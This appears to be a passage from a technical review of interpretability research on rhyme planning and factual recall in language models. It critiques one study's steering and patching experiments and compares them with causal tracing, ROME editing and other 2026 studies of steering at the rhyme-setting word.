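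Method 2 is also very similar to the search that succeeded. In the cosine version of Method 2, Jacopin started with the target word and looked for the features that best matched its embedding. In the successful search, Jacopin started with the features and looked for the word that best matched each one, again by cosine similarity. The results can differ because the feature that best matches "around" may match another word even better. But both searches select CLT features by comparing the same kinds of vectors, so we can't infer from one failing and the other succeeding whether a plan is visible only through sparse features.

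Even the successful method usually failed. Jacopin tried it on Gemma with four poems and 34 alternative rhyme groups, or 136 combinations.

| Highest probability of the injected word | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 9 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 4 |
| One in a million to 0.001 | 25 |
| Less than one in a million | 98 |

The median was about 7 in a billion. With a larger CLT, which has features for individual words, 16 of 264 combinations reached 0.1. The paper's comparison with Claude obscures how rare success was. It sets 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama beside the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude. But the 70% is the share of 25 poems that ended in the injected word, while the Gemma and Llama figures are the probability of one word in the best case.

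### Unequal scoring

The six methods counted as successful only when they made the target the top prediction, while Jacopin judged suppress-and-inject by how much it raised the target's probability. A word with a probability below 0.1 is rarely the top prediction, so suppress-and-inject would have scored roughly 7% at most on the 136 combinations under the rule used for the six methods.

Nine successes in 136 is still better than none in 120. If each of the 120 contrastive pairs had the same 9-in-136 chance of success, all of them would fail only about 1 time in 3,700. But the nine successes came from just three rhyme groups ("-at", "-ound" and "-ack"), so the combinations were far from independent, and the odds depend heavily on whether the contrastive trials included those groups as targets. Unequal scoring makes the gap look much larger than it was, but probably doesn't account for all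 of it.

In the appendix, Jacopin calls the top-word rule a mistake and adds that the six methods failed to suppress the natural rhyme. The natural rhyme typically led the target by about 25 logits, so even an intervention that closed most of the gap would count as a miss under that rule.

The point about suppression applies to the four feature-based methods, which added something new and left the old rhyme in place, but it applies less well to the other two. A contrastive vector adds one group's average and subtracts another's, so it should weaken the old rhyme when the subtracted group is the one with that rhyme. Patching overwrites everything at the chosen position, including any trace of the old rhyme, which could then return only from other positions through attention.

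Suppression also doesn't seem necessary to get an effect. In the first run on Llama, 36 of 47 combinations used injection alone, because most of the rhyme groups had no features to suppress. The injected word's probability peaked at the final prompt token in 40 of the 47 combinations, so at least 29 of those peaks appeared without suppression. Most were small, however, and suppression may still help make a small effect large.

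### The cue for a fact and the end of a poem

The CounterFact patches changed the tokens that name the subject and so determine the answer. In the example poem, the corresponding token is "about". An equivalent test would patch "about" with the last word of a different third line and see whether the rhyme changes. Jacopin instead tried to change the rhyme at the final prompt token, where the model may already have used "about" in earlier layers and can use it again in later ones.

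Jacopin applied suppress-and-inject at every token, including "about", and "around" stayed at its starting level, so moving the intervention would not have been enough by itself. But this result covers only a few features that directly affect the next word, and the heads that attend to "about" may not use those features. Other researchers have shifted rhymes by adding an averaged vector at the rhyme-setting word, which is evidence against the claim that rhymes have no usable direction.

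### What the failed patch should have done

Patching the final prompt token's vector after the last layer always reproduces the donor's next-token scores, because the model computes them from that vector alone. So if the donor poem's top prediction was the target word, the patch will succeed whether the model plans, improvises or repeats a memorised poem.

Jacopin reports 0%, so at least one of those conditions did not hold. The method description does not state which layer was patched or what Gemma predicted from the donor poem without a patch. It describes the donor only as a poem that "would naturally produce the target rhyme". Gemma often fails to rhyme, and when it does rhyme, it may choose a different word from the right rhyme group. If Gemma did not predict the target from the donor poem, the patch could have worked perfectly and still scored 0%.

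The patch may instead have been at an earlier layer, in which case later heads could still attend to "about" in the original poem and bring the old rhyme back. A third possibility is that the patch was at position 23, where the guarantee does not apply. The paper uses "planning site" for the final prompt token, at position 31, but uses the same label for position 23 in its attention measurements.

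Repeating the patch at every layer would settle much of this. Both poems end in the same token, a space, so the two vectors are identical before the first layer, and patching there changes nothing. Patching after the last layer produces the donor's prediction. The output must change somewhere in between, and the layer where it changes would indicate when information about the rhyme reaches the final token, which can't be determined from the single 0% result.

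### Does L21:H5 carry the plan?

Line breaks fall at positions 9, 17 and 25 of the example poem, so position 23 is the word "about", which sets the rhyme. Jacopin was therefore measuring how much L21:H5 attends to that word from the end of the poem. Before any intervention, the head gives it almost a third of its attention, but an improvising model would have to attend to that word too.

A more serious problem is that the injection cannot affect L21:H5. The injected "around" feature belongs to layer 22 and writes only to layers 22 to 25, while L21:H5 is in layer 21. One of the two suppressed features belongs to layer 16, early enough to affect the head. Any shift in L21:H5 during the combined intervention must therefore come from suppression alone. The same is true of the next two heads on the list, in layers 20 and 17, although Jacopin describes the one in layer 20 as picking up the injected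 signal.

This also gives a different explanation for the 13-fold gain. Suppression made a large difference because it was the only half of the intervention that could reach the head, not because it made the injected feature more effective. If so, injection alone should have had no effect on L21:H5. The paper reports a small effect, so perhaps that run used a different feature.

Jacopin also tested whether later layers could reverse the change from "out" to "around". After the usual intervention at position 31, Jacopin injected a feature for "back" at layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the original strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 45.7% to 50.9%, while "back" reached only about 1 in 70,000. This suggests that the "back" feature had little effect at those layers. Jacopin also took the unchanged attention of L21:H5 as evidence that the model had made an irrevocable commitment,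 but a change in layer 23 cannot affect layer 21, whether or not the model has committed.

The lack of overlap between the heads for facts and rhymes in Llama is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five heads chosen at random from Llama's 512 would have a 91% chance of missing all ten of the factual heads. The top-ten lists for individual poems shared up to three heads with the factual list, whereas two random lists of ten would share 0.2 on average. For one poem, the most affected head was L15:H8, which was also the leading head for facts. The comparison excluded it because Jacopin counted only heads that recurred across poems.

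The difference in how facts and rhymes responded to intervention strength has a similar weakness. For facts, Jacopin tracked how closely the residual stream returned to its normal state after a contrastive vector was added. For rhymes, the measurement was how much attention changed under suppress-and-inject. The experiments differed in task, intervention and outcome, so any of the three could explain why only one curve had a threshold.

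### What the July revision withdrew

In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the label "planning site" and withdrew the claim that CLTs are necessary for observing planning. The narrower claim that remains is that CLT-based steering was the only method in the study that worked.

The revision is also more cautious about depth. The April version claimed that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, based on a comparison between Llama, which has 16, and Gemma, which has 26. In Llama, rhyming words appeared among the likely predictions at layers 11 to 14 and then faded, whereas in Gemma they appeared at layer 14 and lasted to the end. Jacopin now presents the threshold as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design. The causal evidence for it was weak. Skipping layers 22 to 25 in Gemma reduced the number of rhyming couplets from 2 out of 10 to 0, a difference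 that chance alone would produce almost half the time.

The revision also corrects an error in the code that checked which features were active. The code read the residual stream after the MLP, but the CLT was trained on the stream before the MLP. The error made three rhyme features appear active at the final prompt token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. Jacopin explains in the September follow-up that all three values should be exactly zero.

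The steering results are still valid because they did not depend on that check, but they no longer support the original interpretation. If the "-out" features were inactive at the final token, suppressing them only added the negative of their vectors and could not have removed a plan. The injection added the vector for "around". So the one method that redirected rhymes in the April study also added fixed vectors to the residual stream.

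## How far residual-stream methods recover facts

Jacopin contrasts facts with rhymes, assuming that residual-stream methods handle facts well. Whether they do depends on the task, because "recovering a fact" can mean at least four things.

| Task | Example | How well residual-stream methods do it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping one known answer for another | Making a model answer "Berlin" instead of "Paris" | Well, if the change is at the subject and not too late |
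| Locating where the model reads the fact | Finding the token and layer that "Paris" depends on | Well for the token, only roughly for the layer |
| Decoding the fact | Computing "Paris" from the vector at "France" | Well for about half of the relations tested |
| Inserting a new fact | Making a model use the name of the user's dog | Badly with averaged vectors, much better with a vector optimised for one subject |

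Jacopin's two experiments on facts, the France–Germany vector and the CounterFact patches, were both swaps. Swapping is the closest of the four to redirecting a rhyme. But a successful swap doesn't show that facts lie along a single direction, or that a vector can carry a fact the model has never learned.

### Tracing a fact to a token

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which activations a factual answer depends on. It compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

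1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every residual-stream vector. The model should predict "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one clean vector, at a chosen token and layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

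The third run uses activation patching to restore one vector from the clean run. The resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle" is that vector's indirect effect. Repeating the run for every token and layer shows where the effects are large.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seems to come from the MLPs. Restoring only their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues also found large effects at the final prompt token in the last layers, as expected.

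Tracing identifies the token more reliably than the layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) explains that restoring one layer's MLP or attention output usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. The best layer also changes with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in".

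### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated how GPT-2 and GPT-J get from the subject to the answer, which a map of indirect effects doesn't show. They blocked attention between chosen tokens for several layers at a time. They describe recall in three steps, using the example "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

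In the early layers, the MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into scores for words in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In later layers, almost half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

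Meanwhile, the final prompt token picks up the relation, here ownership. Blocking its attention to the words outside the subject made the answer 35–45% less likely. Blocking its attention to the subject made the answer up to 60% less likely. This second effect peaked in later layers, so the relation reaches the final token before the information about the subject does.

Attention heads then extract the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the answer was the top word in the attention output at the final token in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

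When an added vector changes the answer, it does so through MLPs that build up a representation of the subject and attention heads that select from it, so factual recall is not purely a matter of moving along a single direction. Jacopin attributes rhymes to sparse features and shifts in attention, but recall also relies on attention, so attention alone can't explain why a method would work on facts and fail on rhymes.

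### Recall in other model families

These findings came from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models from four families, with 100 correctly answered facts. They first restored attention and MLP outputs, as in causal tracing. In a second test, called "severing", they restored the subject's vector but held one type of module at its corrupted values. In a third, they set module outputs to zero and checked how many of the subject's attributes disappeared from its vector.

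| Model | Largest effect when restoring | Effect lost when severing attention | Effect lost when severing MLPs | Large loss of attributes when zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% | Early MLPs |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% | Early MLPs |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Early attention | 8% | 84% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Early attention | None | 84% | Early attention |

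The results for GPT-2 XL and Llama fit the earlier account. In Qwen and the DeepSeek model built on it, two tests suggest that early attention contributes substantially to factual recall, while severing suggests that the MLPs contribute most. Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates attention's contribution, because information can take another route when one layer is cut off.

Some models depart from their family's pattern. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing it in Llama 3.2 3B caused a clear loss of attributes. The 7B DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Park and Jo traced facts in Qwen 2.5 7B and found the main effect in the early MLPs and a smaller one in attention.

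When Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with one-token subjects, Qwen still differed from GPT-2 XL and Llama. Gathering the earlier tokens of a long name therefore does not seem to fully explain the role of attention. The relative roles of MLPs and attention remain uncertain, but the importance of the last subject token in fairly early layers is much better established.

### Decoding a fact with a linear map

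If the subject's vector already contains an attribute, a simple calculation might be enough to decode it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried this with one linear map for each relation, such as "plays the instrument". Let $s$ be the subject's vector at a middle layer and $o$ the final vector from which the model computes the next word. They approximate everything in between by

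$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaged over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate those effects. The map is "faithful" for a subject if it gives the same top word as the full model.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map was faithful for a majority of subjects. But for company CEOs, no linear method was faithful more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. They also tried $s + b$, which adds the same vector to every subject and so most resembles a steering vector. It did considerably worse than the full map. So even a relation that is linear in this sense usually takes a matrix to decode.

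The map can sometimes recover a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The map ranked it first 54% of the time when applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject.

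Later work suggests why some relations are easier to decode with a linear map than others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps matched OLMo-3-7B's answers for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Without using the relation, they also estimated which words each subject's vector promotes after the neutral prompt "{} is known for". The maps tended to match the model more often for relations whose answers ranked higher among those words, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. This fits the idea that decoding works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, though a correlation doesn't show that the maps use the same information.

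Both studies count an answer as correct if its first token matches, which can overstate the map's accuracy. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of them, so a map could match that token without identifying any particular university.

### Swapping needs a different vector for each pair

A linear map also shows how to swap answers. To change the final vector from $o$ to $o'$, Hernandez and colleagues add

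$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the subject's vector, where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. They take $o'$ from another subject that has the desired answer. A swap succeeds only if the new answer becomes the top word, which is the same strict rule that Jacopin used for rhymes. At the best layer for each relation, the edit worked about as well as replacing the subject's vector with the other subject's. Putting the new answer's own vector at the subject's position did not match this, so the edit does more than write the answer into the stream.

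Together with Jacopin's patches, this is good evidence that residual-stream methods can swap known facts. But a vector that works for one pair of answers may not work for another. Suppose we add $s_{\text{Germany}} - s_{\text{France}}$ to the vector for France. The result is exactly the vector for Germany, so the model should answer "Berlin". If we add the same difference to the vector for Spain, the linear approximation gives

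$$o_{\text{Spain}} + o_{\text{Germany}} - o_{\text{France}},$$

which might favour Madrid, Berlin or neither. With a large enough coefficient, the model might answer "Berlin" for every country, but then the vector would mostly be promoting a word, whatever the country.

Tests of facts are also easier to pass than tests of planning, because the model has to give the new answer immediately. Park and Jo found that 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token in Llama's tokenizer.

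### Editing works where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues wanted to insert new facts permanently, so they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP (not the relation matrix above) as a memory that returns a value $v$ when given a key $k$. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's average activity at the last subject token, over a range of contexts. An optimiser then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else about the subject. Finally, ROME updates the weights:

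$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ now gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after an edit, compared with 22.2% before.

The optimiser searches for $v_*$ before any weights change. It substitutes each candidate for the MLP's output at the last subject token, which has the same effect as adding a vector to the residual stream there. So adding a vector at one token can insert a new fact, provided the vector is optimised for that subject and answer.

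ROME's success does not prove that it edits the place where the model stores the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared edit success with causal tracing results for 652 facts in GPT-J. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods normally target, but edits in that range still worked. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

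ROME succeeded over 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But even when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing facts, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Tracing identifies where the model carries a fact, which need not be where an edit can change the output.

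The choice of token still matters. Park and Jo edited facts in two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Edits worked best at the last subject token and much worse just after the subject. Selecting individual neurons may also help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that this gave better edits on one benchmark than methods based on causal tracing.

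Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a stronger reason not to infer location from a successful edit. They used a probe to choose 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, then optimised an edit at those heads. The edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the attention outputs of all layers did, but optimised edits at 16 random heads worked about as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough to match this result.

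With difference-of-means vectors, however, the random heads often had no noticeable effect. An optimised edit can control the output from many places, so its success is weak evidence about where the model normally does the computation. A simple averaged vector has less freedom, so its success is somewhat more informative, for both rhymes and facts.

### Steering vectors as a memory

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested more directly whether an averaged vector can give a model a fact it didn't have. Using Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, Jumle tried to store a user's statement as a vector and use that vector in a later conversation that didn't contain the statement.

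To store "My dog's name is Pepper", Jumle ran the model on a follow-up message with and without that statement in front of it. The stored vector is the difference between the two runs, averaged over the tokens of the follow-up:

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t \big(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The weights $w_t$ are larger where the model is less sure of the next token. Jumle repeated this for three follow-ups and three late layers, and stored each vector with a "key" representing the topic. In a later conversation, the system adds the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at every token where the topic is similar enough to the key. This kept the memory out of unrelated conversations, where about 98% of replies were the same as without it.

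The tests covered 41 statements. For preferences, a language model scored each coherent reply +1 if it suited the user and −1 if it went against the preference. Any other reply scored 0. The table shows the change in average score at strength 1 for leanings and dislikes, and the best results at any strength for the others.

| Content | Example | Result for the 2B and 9B models |
|---|---|---|
| 15 general leanings | Being vegetarian | +0.20 and +0.11, compared with +0.72 and +0.81 with the statement in the prompt |
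| 8 dislikes | Hating jazz | +0.23 and +0.25, or −0.38 and −0.37, depending on what was subtracted |
| 6 specific preferences | Living in Norway | At most +0.14 |
| 12 facts | The name of the user's dog | Used correctly in at most 15% and 12% of replies, compared with 96% and 98% with the fact in the prompt |

General leanings survived best, but only within a narrow range of strengths. At strength 2, the judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, and the result failed Jumle's preregistered test. A majority vote of three judges from other model families gave more favourable results at that strength, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28.

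The results for dislikes depended on the reference run. When Jumle subtracted a run with the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", the vector pushed replies away from jazz. When Jumle instead subtracted the average of runs about hating other kinds of music, the vector mostly represented the concept of jazz, and the 9B model recommended Miles Davis. The same problem affects difference-of-means vectors for rhymes.

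The stored vectors failed in a different way on facts. At strength 2, over 85% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating a word, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle's explanation is that attention retrieves whatever each question requires when the statement is in the prompt, whereas averaging keeps only what is useful for every question, which for a name is little more than a push to say it. Consistent with this, the right word ranked among the stored vectors' top ten only in about the last sixth of the network, and its median rank halfway through was around 70,000.

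This is a failure of averaged vectors applied across whole stretches of text in late layers. ROME's search for $v_*$ shows that a better vector at a better position can insert a fact, although Meng and colleagues did not test it on personal facts like a dog's name.

Jumle's small follow-up experiment shows that recovery depends on which token is patched. It used seven facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B, with prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a second version that replaced "Pepper" with "Rocky". Jumle patched vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run. Patching "dog" in the question recovered none of the difference between the two answers at any layer, while patching the name recovered all of it until the late layers. In the smaller model, blocking attention from the answer position to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt,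 but only in the last five layers. Blocking attention to "dog" removed none of that benefit.

For facts stored in the weights, the subject is usually the right token to patch, but here the model took the answer from where the prompt stated it. Patching only "dog" would have revealed no trace of the fact, even though it was fully recoverable from another token.

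## Steering and patching the word that sets the rhyme

A rhyme, like the name of Jumle's dog, might be recoverable from one token but not from another. Jacopin's six methods appear to have acted at the final prompt token, a space just before the rhyme. Two other studies from 2026 intervened at the word that sets the rhyme instead, and both changed the rhyme in most of the models they tested.

### One vector at one token

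Maar and colleagues wanted a planning test that took little enough compute to run on many models, since training a CLT for even one modest model takes days on an expensive GPU. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ing", "-air" and "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They kept 20 lines per family for testing and used the other 85 to build steering vectors. Each first line came after the heading "A rhyming couplet:", and the model had to write the entire second line.

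To steer from "-ing" to "-air", for example, they did the following.

1. They made a difference-of-means vector from the two families' training lines, at one token and one layer, and multiplied it by 1.5.
2. They gave the model a test line ending in an "-ing" word and added the vector at the same token and layer, and nowhere else.
3. They let the model write the second line and checked whether its last word belonged to the "-air" family.

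With a multiplier of 1, the vector would cover exactly the distance between the two averages. Slightly larger multipliers worked more consistently, perhaps because the extra length makes up for errors in the estimated direction. The vector got worse when too many training lines in a family ended in the same word, so for some families the researchers replaced the whole set with five lines for each of 17 words.

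Maar and colleagues tried steering at the rhyme-setting word and at the newline, each at many layers, and kept the combination of token and layer with the largest effect. Picking the best of many combinations overstates the effect a little. But each of the 20 pairs of families had 1,000 steered couplets (50 for each test line), so chance alone could not produce a large effect.

### Which models responded

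The 23 models had between 1B and 32B parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most were included both as a base model and as an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. In nearly all of them, steering at the rhyme-setting word produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

The weakest results came from two exceptions, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. They were the worst at rhyming even without steering, and steering reached the target substantially less often than their normal rate. They are also close relatives of the models that Jacopin used, the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The study with the broadest success probably did not include Jacopin's models. Neither is on the list of planned models that the project posted on Manifund, a charitable funding platform.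 The smallest Gemma 2 on that list has 9B parameters and the smallest Llama has 3B, though the final selection differed somewhat from the plan.

Small models also needed more data. A vector from a few lines, or even a single pair, could steer the most capable models, while additional examples helped the weaker models most.

Steering at the rhyme-setting word had an effect in all the models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in some of the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme-setting word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme bypasses the newline, because later words can attend directly to the rhyme-setting word.

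They tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the rhyme-setting word, the newline or both. The block presumably applied only to attention from words in the second line, since otherwise the newline could not have received the rhyme from the earlier word. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked but still rhymed well when only one was, so either token can supply the rhyme if the other is unavailable.

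### Patching fourteen models

Ma and Rui asked where models hold information about the rhyme and whether that information moves. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.6B to 70B parameters.

Ma and Rui started with linear probes. They took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines, and had each model write its own. They then trained probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the rhyming word the model had chosen, and tested them on the other 200. One probe used the activations at the newline, and another used those at the first token of the second line. If the newline held only the information that any nearby token holds, the two probes should have been about equally accurate.

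The newline probe was clearly better in the largest models. Its lead grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B to 38 in Gemma 3 27B, but it was too small to distinguish from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama models up to 8B. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, and these predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyming words came about eight tokens after the newline on average, so probes cannot generally predict words that far ahead as well as they predicted the rhymes.

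The patching experiments used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". Both prompts in a pair gave the same opening words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and the model completed the line. In one case, after the vector at "dread" was patched into the "doom" prompt, the completed line was "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". Because the paired words mean nearly the same thing, a change of topic is unlikely to explain the new rhyme.

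The table shows the share of lines that switched to the donor's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one token. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

| Family | Patching the rhyme-setting word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1% (0.6B), 15% (1.7B), 42% (4B), 53% (8B), 63% (14B), 76% (32B) | 1–7% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% (1B), 78% (4B), 90% (12B), 85% (27B) | 67% (27B), 0–1% in the others |
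| Llama 3 | 59% (1B), 87% (3B), 79% (8B), 75% (70B) | 0–2% |

The 1B Llama model is presumably Llama 3.2 1B, one of the two models Jacopin used. If so, a residual-stream method can redirect its rhymes more than half the time.

### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

Patching one layer at a time showed why Gemma 3 27B is different. In its early layers, patching the rhyme-setting word worked well and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30, the effect at the rhyme-setting word dropped sharply and the effect at the newline rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Before this "handoff", as Ma and Rui call it, the rest of the model gets the rhyme from the rhyme-setting word, and afterwards mainly from the newline. Patching only the rhyme-setting word, and only in late layers, would therefore have little effect, just as late patches to the subject of a fact had no effect in Llama.

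Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had no handoff. Probes could predict the rhyme from the newline in these models too, but patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, so the models apparently did not use the rhyme information at that position.

To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly the newline attended to the rhyme-setting word. In the top three heads, 95% to 99% of the newline's attention went to that word. Patching the outputs of up to three heads at the newline had almost no effect, but patching five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines. Three of the five are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30, just before the newline starts to determine the rhyme.

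Path patching gave a cleaner test because it changed only what the five heads carried from the rhyme-setting word to the newline. This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's entire vector at the best layer. Using more heads lowered the rate to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLP outputs at the newline.

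The same pattern appeared with steering vectors, which they made from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme families. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the rhyme-setting word stopped working around layer 30, while steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the target rhyme in 85–95% of lines. In the other two large models, steering worked only at the rhyme-setting word. The success rates of steering and patching aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differed. Still, adding one averaged direction worked at least as well as copying a whole vector, which is hard to reconcile with Jacopin's claim that a planned rhyme has no direction in the residual stream.

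To test whether any disruption would have the same effect, Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the rhyme-setting word in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B with either zeros or a vector from a sentence about the weather. Almost no lines switched to the donor's rhyme, whereas the correct patch switched up to 90% and 96% of lines on the "fright" and "fear" pair. These controls covered only the rhyme-setting word. For the newline, the best comparison is the comma just before it in Gemma's prompts, where patching did almost nothing.

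The main weakness is the sample of only five prompt pairs. At layer 33 of Gemma 3 27B, the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 48% to 78%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and it is unclear whether the same five heads would matter for other rhymes. The handoff is better supported, because steering reproduced it with many more prompts and Maar and colleagues also found that the newline matters in this model.

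### Why the six methods may have failed

The three experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Jacopin's six methods | Maar and colleagues | Ma and Rui, patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Final prompt token, apparently | Rhyme-setting word or newline | Each token separately |
| Left for the model to write | Only the rhyme | The whole second line | All but the first few words of the second line |
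| Success | One target word becomes the top prediction | The line ends in any word from the target family | The line ends in any word with the donor's rhyme |
| Examples used | Number per rhyme group not given | 85 lines per family | One donor prompt at a time |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, base | 23 models, 1B to 32B | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B |

Position can clearly determine whether an intervention works. When Ma and Rui patched the opening words of the second line at every layer, the rhyme never switched, even in models where patching the rhyme-setting word usually worked. But those words came well before the rhyme. Suppress-and-inject sometimes worked at Jacopin's final prompt token, which came immediately before the rhyme, so position may not be the whole explanation.

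The effect of steering also depends on how much of the line the model has left to write. After "And found a hidden passage", few words make sense, and most of them don't have the target rhyme, so a steering vector has to overcome that context. A model that writes the whole line can lead up to a rhyming word that makes sense, so a weaker vector may be enough.

How success was measured probably matters as well. Maar and colleagues found it much harder to steer toward a particular word, "night" or "light", than toward a rhyme family. Steering toward a word changed its frequency by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Under Jacopin's rule, a vector that reliably produced "-ight" words would have scored zero if the target was "night" and the top prediction was always "light". However, Jacopin also reports that contrastive steering never raised the probability for any of 20 rhyme groups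 above 0.5%. If that figure includes every word in a group, looser scoring would not have helped.

The number of examples could matter because small models need more of them. Strength is a less likely explanation, since Jacopin tried a wide range of settings. The model could also be the cause, because neither of the other studies appears to have tested Gemma 2 2B.

In September, Jacopin tried a version of Maar and colleagues' method on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Jacopin added the vector at the last token of the prompt, presumably the newline, at a fixed layer about 80% of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues had the most success at the rhyme-setting word in earlier layers. Jacopin also measured how often lines rhymed, not how often they ended in the target rhyme family. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate fell from 60% to 30%. The vector may have redirected lines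 to the new rhyme, which no longer matched the first line, or it may only have disrupted them. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose by 20 percentage points with a multiplier of 1, which redirection would not explain.

Jacopin also objects that the same multiplier produces vectors of very different lengths in different models, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. This makes comparisons between models harder, but the multiplier partly accounts for scale, because a value of 1.5 always means one and a half times the distance between the model's own averages for the two families.

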